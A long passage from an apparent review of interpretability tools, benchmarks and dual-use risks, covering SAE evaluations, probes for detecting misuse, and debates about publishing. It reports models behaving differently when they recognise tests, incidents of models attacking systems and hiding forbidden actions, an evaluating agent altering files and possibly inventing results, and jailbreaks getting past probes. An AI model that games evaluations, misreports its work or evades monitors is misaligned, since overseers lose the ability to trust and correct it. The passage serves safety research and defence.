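The main findings held up well, but the details were less consistent. Blocking the earlier heads' influence on the third name mover slightly raised the logit difference, when it should have lowered it. In the second study, the accuracy of probes trained with *MURANO* to tell true statements from false ones differed from the published figures by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons. The reproductions are good evidence that *MURANO* can run these experiments, but they don't show that researchers make fewer mistakes with it, and neither does the comparison of code length. Testing every attention head on the apple task took 17 statements with *MURANO* and 35 with NNsight alone, according to *MURANO*'s developers.

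Interpreto also joins several steps into one package, from collecting activations to finding and labelling concepts. The papers for Interpreto, *MURANO* and CircuitKIT each include a table comparing the new library with existing ones, and in each table only the new library has every feature listed. The developers of each library chose which features to compare, so the tables are more useful for finding gaps in the older tools than for choosing between the new ones.

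Three libraries built to reduce fragmentation could also add to it. A circuit file from CircuitKIT is not interchangeable with a *MURANO* result, and each library depends on others that keep changing. When CircuitKIT's developers described it in July 2026, they had checked it only against TransformerLens 2.18, although version 3.0 had come out three months earlier. A Python environment can hold only one version of a package, so a researcher who wants both CircuitKIT and TransformerBridge needs two environments until CircuitKIT supports version 3.0.

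### Open-source and source-available licences

TransformerLens, NNsight and Interpreto are open source in the standard sense. All three use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

CircuitKIT is source-available, meaning anyone can read the code but the licence limits what they may do with it. Research, evaluation, education and audits are free. Commercial use requires a separate licence from Lexsi Labs, and nobody may use the library to weaken the safety behaviour of a deployed model. Seth and colleagues say they avoided an open-source licence because they rely on this restriction to limit misuse.

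The restriction gives Lexsi Labs legal grounds to act against a company that breaks it, but it can't stop someone from downloading the code and ignoring the terms. Many of CircuitKIT's methods also come from published papers, some of which have their own code. The restriction is therefore a fairly weak safeguard, although it may deter businesses that care about their legal position.

The commercial restriction more clearly affects who can maintain and share the code. If the maintainers of an MIT-licensed library leave, any university or company can copy the project and continue it, or sell support for it to pay for the work. Anyone who took over CircuitKIT would still be bound by its commercial restriction. TransformerLens's maintainers also could not add CircuitKIT's code and still offer the whole library under MIT terms.

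### Coding agents as users and contributors

Developers now expect AI coding agents to use and extend these libraries. NDIF provides instructions that let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex load up-to-date information about NNsight, and a file that directs agents to the right documentation for each task. The *vLLM-lens* documentation suggests that coding agents should find it easy to add hooks by editing the source code. If so, a fast plug-in with few built-in features is a more reasonable design, because users can add what they need.

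Agents may also make maintenance easier. Larson hopes they will eventually write complete TransformerLens adapters, not just first drafts. Supporting new models was the library's biggest burden for years, so automating that work could save more maintainer time than any of the donations paid for.

But an agent can write an adapter much faster than a person can check one. Every new adapter has to pass TransformerLens's verification suite before it joins the library, and an agent can keep revising its code until it passes. Errors the suite misses, such as misplaced hook points, therefore matter more. The main suite doesn't yet cover Mamba models because it assumes the structure of a transformer, so Mamba has 81 separate tests. When an agent edits a private copy of vLLM-Lens for one experiment, the only tests may be those the researcher thinks to run.

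Instructions for agents can also go out of date. A third-party guide to TransformerLens for coding agents still names Meyer as the maintainer. That is harmless, but outdated advice about loading models could lead an agent to overlook version 3's change in weight processing.

Whole studies run by agents have the same problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release their random seeds and execution traces, the records of what the code did when it ran. Without those records, a reader can't tell whether an agent obtained the number it reported or only wrote plausible code.

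*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. It is built on Claude Code and uses Scribe, a tool from Goodfire that has agents work in notebooks, where their results and errors stay visible. In early trials, its developers found that the checking agent might alter the files it was evaluating, so they restricted its access and tracked every change. They also added a second agent to check that the first had not invented its replication results.

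Agents could also make libraries such as *MURANO* and CircuitKIT seem less necessary, since agents are good at writing code that converts one library's output for another. But if an agent writes a new converter for every project, someone has to check each one. A shared converter needs checking only once per version, and other users may catch errors the first reviewer missed.

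## How benchmarks change the speed and direction of research

A benchmark can help researchers compare methods faster, and its results can change what they work on. It can also lead them to improve a score without getting closer to their goal. In interpretability, there is good evidence that this has happened, some evidence that benchmarks have redirected research, and little more than anecdotes about whether they have sped it up.

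### Faster comparison

Nobody seems to have measured whether having a benchmark shortens the time the field takes to find out if a new method works. This measurement would be needed to show that benchmarks speed up research.

The history of SAEs suggests that benchmarks can speed up research. Groups such as Google DeepMind had spent much of the previous year on SAEs, but in early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only a few studies in which SAEs helped with a practical task. Each study examined a single example, and the baselines varied in quality. There were also surprisingly few negative results. SAEBench, AxBench and a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 datasets all appeared in 2025, so within a year researchers had far more evidence about what SAEs were good for.

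Improvements to the Jacobian lens also came quickly. Within a few months of its release, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had compared it with the R-lens and their own J++ lens on the same evaluations and released the code. The common evaluations may explain this speed, but the lens also takes little compute and is easy to share, which may explain it equally well.

SAEBench's TPP test let researchers compare SAE designs quickly in 2025, but only Chanin's audit in 2026 showed how noisy the results were. Anyone who chose a design in the meantime because of a modest lead on TPP may have been relying on random variation.

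### Better scores without better features

If a score improves while a separate measure of the goal stays flat or gets worse, that is evidence that the score has replaced the goal. The clearest examples in interpretability come from the older, informal practice of judging SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream did much more damage than papers suggested. The model then usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers made this hard to see by reporting loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq's estimate depends on extrapolating from other models. Nanda replied that this is hard to do well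 and that the field didn't know how to evaluate the quality of an SAE.

The sparsity score had a different flaw, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in March 2025. If $f_i$ is the proportion of tokens on which entry $i$ is active, the average number of active entries per token is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0 = \sum_i f_i$$

An entry that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to this sum, the same as 500 entries that are each active on 0.1% of tokens. Training with this penalty therefore does little to prevent entries that are active very often, and many of those seem to have no clear meaning. The team added a second term that grows with the square of the frequency, so that the penalty has the form

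$$\sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

With $f_0 = 0.1$, the single frequent entry costs 3.0, while the 500 rare ones together still cost only about 0.5.

The new penalty removed most of the entries that were active very often. When the team weighted each entry by how often it was active, interpretability stayed the same or improved. Reconstruction at a given sparsity got slightly worse, so a researcher who looked only at the usual scores would have rejected the change. Gemma Scope 2 later included a similar penalty.

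Automated interpretation scores can mislead in a similar way. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which nearly all the entries detect particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable entries do all the reconstruction. Its average interpretability score would be excellent. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each entry activates, which would expose the problem.

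Researchers optimised reconstruction and sparsity because they could measure them, without anyone needing to game a benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues later showed with artificial data that good reconstruction guarantees little. So a field without formal benchmarks can still optimise the wrong score. SAEBench helped to correct this mistake, and there isn't yet comparable evidence that researchers are overfitting to SAEBench or MIB.

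### Google DeepMind's test of SAE probes

Smith and colleagues found the problem with frequent entries during a larger project on whether SAEs were useful at all. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new. The team looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and that seemed likely to give SAEs an advantage.

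The team chose to detect prompts with harmful intent, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A probe had to keep working on new datasets and new jailbreaks. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do this well, because an ordinary probe can use the whole activation and may pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

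| | Training and validation | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Prompts that only look harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of adversarial text | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Instructions that make a harmful request harmless | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms |

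There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from the new conditions. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They mostly used each feature's highest value in the prompt.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and over 0.999 under the new conditions. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind. But under the new conditions they were noticeably worse than the ordinary probe, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

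The team suspected that the SAEs were at fault, because Google DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary text instead of the model's own conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, by about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 under the new conditions. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for generalising.

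Smith and colleagues couldn't determine why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE might lack some of the right concepts, or the SAE might represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten an ordinary probe.

The experiment was also better suited to revealing a weakness in SAEs than an advantage, because the baseline scored above 0.999 and an SAE probe could at best have tied. The team had said beforehand that a close result from a different kind of method would count in favour of SAEs, but a harder task would have been a fairer test of whether they could beat the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets included many harder tasks, and SAE probes gave no consistent advantage there either.

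SAEs did help the team clean its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because all the questions were in the harmless set. Without this discovery, the ordinary probe might have relied on question marks and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could have found the fault given more time, but aren't sure they would have noticed it without SAEs.

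### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. They say their own result wouldn't have been enough to justify this, and they also cite Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, AxBench on steering, and a separate negative result on unlearning. No single failure was decisive, since any one task might be a poor fit for SAEs. But if SAEs were a big advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods.

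This is fairly direct evidence that tests changed what a major team worked on, because the team cited them as its reasons. The evidence for a wider shift is weaker. Nobody seems to have counted SAE projects before and after these results, and Google DeepMind released the huge Gemma Scope 2 collection nine months later. That release is consistent with the team's earlier position, which was that it would keep SAEs as a tool and that others should continue to study their limitations. It also shows that a team can lower the priority of a research area and still invest heavily in it.

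Strong baselines probably mattered more than standard datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team describes being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a good baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives and had published more favourable results a few months earlier, but stricter comparisons changed their conclusion.

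### The case for proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the team's argument from SAEs to interpretability as a whole. It recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that stands in for an aim researchers can't test yet, such as finding hidden goals in a future system. The paper advises researchers to choose another task if success wouldn't convince them that they were closer to that aim. It also advises them to try simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and to develop complicated ones only when those fail.

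The team says that it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. It learned much more once it tested them on probing and unlearning. SAEs did succeed, mainly at discovering unexpected things, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team also cites a partial exception to their weak probing results, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information but did worse on English-only data.

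Its main example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the usual alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

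Steering may have caused part of the 8% rather than revealing it, because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but recommends checking for it. It also warns that proxy tasks can mislead researchers, as reconstruction scores can. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy benchmark but fail against a careful liar.

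The negative results probably explain why the team lost confidence in SAEs, but new model behaviour and short timelines explain much of what it chose to do next. The team thought models had become more interesting to study because they now sometimes cheat, scheme or recognise when they are being tested. Existing interpretability methods worked poorly on long written reasoning and on agents. The team also puts substantial probability on transformative AI within two to five years, so it prefers work that could be useful soon. Nanda, who leads the team, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda.

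### Anthropic's reasons for a similar change

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved substantially toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science on how models think and generalise.

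Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. First, Anthropic needs interpretability to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Second, models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

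Tests of what new models could do influenced this decision, but comparisons of interpretability methods did not. Anthropic would still have had incidents to explain even if a benchmark like MIB had stayed the same all year. Two leading teams moving in the same direction is therefore weak evidence that interpretability benchmarks influenced both.

Both accounts also come from the companies themselves and were written after the fact. A company that sells AI systems has an interest in research that makes them easier to deploy. Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy, which outsiders can't easily check.

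Newer methods increasingly come with practical tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, tested natural language autoencoders on auditing a deliberately misaligned model as well as on reconstruction. They reported that agents equipped with the autoencoders beat the baselines at the audit and could succeed even without the model's training data.

### Can a benchmark come too early?

The strongest objection to this approach is that nobody can design a test for a discovery that hasn't happened. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that planning for impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another reader replied that modest, incremental work produces the vast majority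 of progress and can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources to apply, but benchmarks compare them with methods that don't examine the model's internals and need fewer resources. It warns that researchers will continue only the work that beats these simpler methods, even if other work would have taught them more about the model. This is a real danger when the goal is understanding, but the objection is much weaker when the goal is to detect harmful prompts. If a simple probe can do this well, a company has no reason to use an SAE that takes more resources.

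Google DeepMind accepts part of the objection. It says that undirected research may well produce the most important insights, that some of the field should pursue it, and that its members disagree about how much to do. But it thinks this curiosity-driven work is already too common, because researchers enjoy it. It recommends that researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective way to test their findings. They can extend the period once if they still have no such test.

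Google DeepMind's own examples suggest that two weeks of exploration can be too short. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking that it was in real use. Another project, supervised by Lindsey, spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before it found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent it. The team turned to practical questions only after that, such as whether the direction could make models resist jailbreaks. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task. It thinks that Lindsey's team was able to explore because the team had unusual access to new models and good judgement.

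A field can also abandon a line of research without any benchmark. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers largely gave up on single neurons because of a few famous confusing examples and a theory that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. They turned instead to SAEs and other methods with reconstruction objectives. Cammarata now thinks they misread the examples. In one old image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are also predictable and can have short descriptions.

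Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and it may be too optimistic. If it is right, an early benchmark that compared neurons with learned features might have kept more people working on neurons. A bad benchmark, such as one that scored every method on how sparsely it reconstructs activations, could equally have made the mistaken move away from neurons look correct.

Weak tests have so far caused more documented harm than tests introduced early. Researchers have described in detail how poor measures and baselines misled them about SAEs, and there is no equally clear case of a benchmark stopping a good idea from being pursued. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because an idea that nobody pursues leaves little evidence of what it would have produced. It still seems reasonable to explore without a benchmark and require an objective test before claiming success. Lindsey works roughly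 this way, using objective tasks mainly to validate findings, and Google DeepMind recommends a similar approach for exploratory projects. In practice, researchers mostly disagree about how long to explore first.

### Proposals for common standards

Besides building benchmarks around particular tasks, the field could also agree on standards for all interpretability claims. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means that an experiment could prove the claim wrong, that the claim holds across repeated runs and changes in the data, and that it correctly anticipates how the model will behave in new situations.

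They illustrate the difference with a translation model that makes a doctor male in Spanish when the English sentence doesn't specify a gender. If a neuron causes the masculine word and every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron might be responding to doctors, which would suggest bias, or simply to men. Repeating the experiment on the same data can't distinguish these explanations, because both fit it equally well. The explanations predict different results for a female doctor, so researchers need a new example like that to tell them apart.

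Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which make decisions through concepts chosen by people | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The table is useful as a summary of the literature, but a reviewer couldn't use it to accept or reject a paper, because "maybe" has no threshold. Its ratings also cover whole families, although falsifiability depends mostly on how a researcher states a claim. For example, "This feature is about rivers" is hard to disprove, but a claim about the same SAE feature could be easy to disprove if it were stated as "Removing this feature will stop the model from mentioning rivers in these 100 prompts."

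In November 2026, Barez and colleagues' survey proposed a more detailed framework, a single protocol that evaluates mechanistic claims along five dimensions. They intend it for methods of all kinds, whereas SAEBench applies only to SAEs. A common protocol would make it easier to see, for example, that a circuit is faithful but unstable, or that a probe is accurate but lacks causal support. But it could also encourage researchers to optimise for five numbers instead of one, so the choice of tasks and baselines would still matter.

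No benchmark, conference or laboratory seems to have adopted either proposal. The survey cites the May paper among several recent calls for higher standards, but this is weak evidence of wider support because Fazl Barez is an author of both the survey and the paper. The November protocol is only weeks old. Some researchers already follow parts of the May proposal without using its name. For instance, Google DeepMind had suggested months earlier that a falsifiable prediction could serve as a proxy task.

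Researchers would probably adopt the standards only if someone made them compulsory. MIB's leaderboard runs the evaluation itself, so it can require every entry to use the same hidden test set. A conference could ask authors to state a prediction in advance, repeat the experiment with different random seeds and report a strong baseline, even without agreement on a complete protocol.

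## The risk that the same tools help people misuse models

A tool that locates what produces a behaviour in a model can also help someone weaken or remove that behaviour, including behaviour that developers train in for safety, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Such tools are called dual-use. In 2024, researchers found that refusal had a fairly simple internal basis in the open-weight models they studied, and that changing it affected whether the models refused. Barez and colleagues point out that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as it can suppress it, and that a method for correcting a false belief in a model can also insert one. They class such attacks as a current risk.

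Whether possible misuse justifies restricting the tools depends on their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what people could do without them. The answer differs for models that anyone can download, closed models, and research that makes AI more capable.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with a model's weights can already fine-tune it, which can undo trained-in refusals. They can also change activations without an interpretability library, using a few lines of code and PyTorch's own hooks. Withdrawing TransformerLens or NNsight would therefore hinder researchers far more than it would hinder attackers.

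Interpretability could still add to the risk if it made changes to models more precise. Barez and colleagues warn that as knowledge editing improves, it becomes more likely to enable harmful attacks that go undetected. For example, someone could edit a popular model to give false information on one subject and share the copy as if it were the original. People who downloaded it might not notice, because the model would otherwise behave normally.

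No one seems to have published a measurement of how much harm interpretability tools make possible beyond what fine-tuning already allows. The main reason to believe they add little is that the alternatives are easy to use. That is a good argument when it comes to removing a model's refusals, but a weaker one when it comes to making subtle edits.

### Knowledge carried over to closed models

An outsider can't attach a hook to a closed model, but might learn about it by studying an open model that works in a similar way. Barez and colleagues suggest that a published analysis of how a model refuses could help an attacker write requests that avoid the mechanism. If a company used publicly known SAE features as an alarm, attackers could try to avoid activating them. The survey presents these as possibilities and doesn't describe an actual attack of this kind. It isn't clear how often such knowledge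 would carry over to a closed model, since feature dictionaries are specific to one model and outsiders usually can't check whether a closed model has the same mechanism.

Attackers also have an easier option, which is to keep trying. If they can make many attempts, they have much less need to understand a model's circuits. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report on attacks against Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded in about 8% of its attempts, but over many attempts it succeeded at least once for 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test.

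### Insights that speed up capabilities

Some researchers worry less about attackers than about AI developers, who could use a better understanding of models to build stronger ones sooner. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists more efficient architectures and better training procedures among the field's possible benefits, but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see these as drawbacks.

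The best-known case is H3, an alternative to the transformer whose designers drew on interpretability research. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, discussed it in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Chan knew of several capability advances credited to interpretability, but none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Chan warned that this is only weakly reassuring, because the list is short, few advances of any kind last, and a single success could matter a great deal.

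*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, gives a less reassuring example. It credits the study of attention sinks (positions that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain) and unusually large activation values with many fundamental improvements to models. The essay counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, so the two accounts disagree partly about what the word means. If the essay is right, insights that help developers may come from close study of transformers in general, and restricting SAEs or libraries for patching would not prevent those insights.

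Open weights already let developers try out changes and keep what works. According to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), most past advances came from trial and error combined with high-level insights, not from a detailed understanding of networks. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety. Its small effect on capabilities so far may only mean that it hasn't worked very well yet.

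### Probes that look for misuse

Monitoring is the defensive use with the best measurements. A company that hosts a model can have a second language model read every conversation, but a comparably capable second model could double the cost. A probe is much cheaper because it reads activations the first model has already computed.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that used Flash only when the probe was uncertain did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

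Anthropic uses probes against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system used an eighth of the compute of a two-stage system without probes, and a fortieth of that of a single large classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single method that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

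Reflection AI's probe monitors long sessions in which a model uses tools. Alfano and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult validation set. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi had only a prompt. Text monitors did better on isolated requests at low false-alarm rates. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

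With the probe on its own GPU, Beam's total output fell by only 0.6% with 64 users, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the system used five GPUs instead of four. When the probe shared one of the original four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Some of this work grew directly out of open research. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected extends the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in their public comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with designs based on Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and built it into the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. At least for probes, a 2025 assessment by Sharkey and colleagues is now out of date. They wrote that interpretability had produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in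 practice.

Probes don't stop a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, notes that existing jailbreaks still got past every method in the Google DeepMind study more than 1% of the time. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the recorded attacks on Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But 16 of the 88 behaviours still had at least one undetected success, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

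A probe also protects a model only when the company runs the model, because someone with a downloaded copy can leave the probe out. Probes therefore help least with open models, which are the only ones attackers can use interpretability tools on directly.

### Audits and safeguards that resist tampering

Companies also use activations to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring starts with classifiers that read activations at every token the model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems, such as unauthorised access or data theft, to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole system uses about 20% as much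 compute as the inference it monitors. OpenAI doesn't report the activation classifiers' share, but it is probably small, given the other companies' figures.

Audits before release may also come to depend more on models' internals. Because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading it. Activations are an obvious place to look, but in AuditBench, asking a model many varied questions revealed more than the interpretability tools did. There is therefore better evidence that such audits are needed than that the tools can do them well.

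For open-weight models, the most valuable safeguard would be one that fine-tuning can't remove. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter language models whose developers built safety into the original training. The models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. If they resisted because they had never learned the dangerous material, interpretability tools shouldn't be able to extract it either. But this kind of training is expensive, and a model that can search the internet might find what its developers left out.

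Interpretability can help developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. PISCES, a method that Barez and colleagues discuss, uses SAE features to find and edit the parameters associated with a dangerous concept. It reduced accuracy on the targeted concepts to nearly chance while preserving general ability. According to the survey, such methods may leave some of the knowledge accessible through certain prompts, with no sign of failure. So far, the stronger evidence of resistance to tampering comes from changes to training, which don't require interpretability.

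### The publication debate

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post after H3 caused concern among safety researchers. They concluded that no general rule fits all interpretability research, because the right choice depends on how much a finding helps safety compared with capabilities. They recommend publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work first to a few trusted people and organisations. They also expect a small number of decisions to account for most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe too.

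The people they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that would share research freely among its members, keep it from outsiders and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. Bushnaq wanted stronger norms of secrecy, including informal non-disclosure agreements, in place before they were needed. Bushnaq thought real safety might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, and expected that understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Nobody is close to that level of understanding, so this is mainly an argument for preparing early.

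Nanda opposed secrecy and wanted a large, thriving field that included academics excited about capabilities. Nanda and Stephen Casper both thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish, since work too dangerous to share is often not worth doing. Casper added that many interpretability techniques make models worse at their tasks, which limits the techniques' appeal to developers.

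In the comments, one reader called Anthropic's early work on transformer circuits great but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful", because it could also inspire better architectures. Nanda replied that attracting many researchers to the problem could be a huge benefit. Another commenter saw no reason for special caution about interpretability beyond a general principle of not advancing capabilities.

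Very little of this exchange concerns attackers, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) discusses them by drawing on computer security. Criminals use encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, but so do dissidents, journalists and victims of abuse. Security researchers have overwhelmingly argued for studying such tools openly, partly because nobody can reduce harms they don't understand. The paper describes the parallel with AI as limited. One difference is that a software company can often fix a flaw before researchers publish it. Barez and colleagues recommend this kind of cooperation for flaws in deployed models, which should work well for closed models. The maker of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't fix the copies people already have.

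Barez and colleagues still reject restrictions on interpretability research itself. They argue that openness lets others check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. But they advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it.

Sharkey and colleagues worry about another kind of misuse, in which companies exaggerate what interpretability has achieved. Companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false. Secrecy would make such claims harder to rebut, since fewer outsiders would have the evidence.

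Researchers don't yet have a shared way to address misuse risks in their papers. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a way to separate the concepts that a single neuron represents, acknowledges that its methods could help someone design attacks or manipulate a model's output, but concludes that standard responsible-use practices are enough. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) marks the checklist question about safeguards as not applicable, stating that interpretability research poses no such risks. Both papers may be right that their own risk is small, but the second paper's claim about interpretability research in general is too broad to be a good default.

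### Four ways to release a tool

Full release does nothing to prevent misuse, which harms its victims and burdens the developers who have to respond. But it lets every researcher use and check the work, which is how Chanin and Chen found faults in widely used tests. For a general library that reads and edits activations, full release seems clearly the best option, because attackers could easily use other tools instead.

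Delaying release helps only if someone uses the time. A company that learns of a weakness in its monitor can retrain the monitor before the details are published. When an insight could make models more capable, a delay gives trusted groups a head start on safety work, as Hobbhahn and Chan propose, but developers can still use the insight later. Researchers outside the trusted group have to wait, and students and independent researchers are the most likely to be excluded.

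A laboratory can also release code without the trained components. This would stop people who lack the compute to train their own, but a well-funded attacker could train replacements. It would also seriously hinder small research groups, few of which could afford to recreate something like Gemma Scope. Probes and steering vectors take little compute to train, so withholding them would hardly slow anyone down. The main exception is a probe that a company uses to detect misuse, because an attacker with a copy could practise against it without setting off any alarms. The company therefore has good reason to publish the design but keep the trained weights private.

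Structured access lets researchers experiment on a model without giving them its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present NNsight and NDIF, the service that runs experiments on shared models, as an answer to earlier calls for such access. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes structured access as a middle way between closed models, which outsiders can't examine, and open ones, which can't be withdrawn once released. A host can add safety measures as new risks appear and limit downloads so that nobody copies the weights unnoticed.

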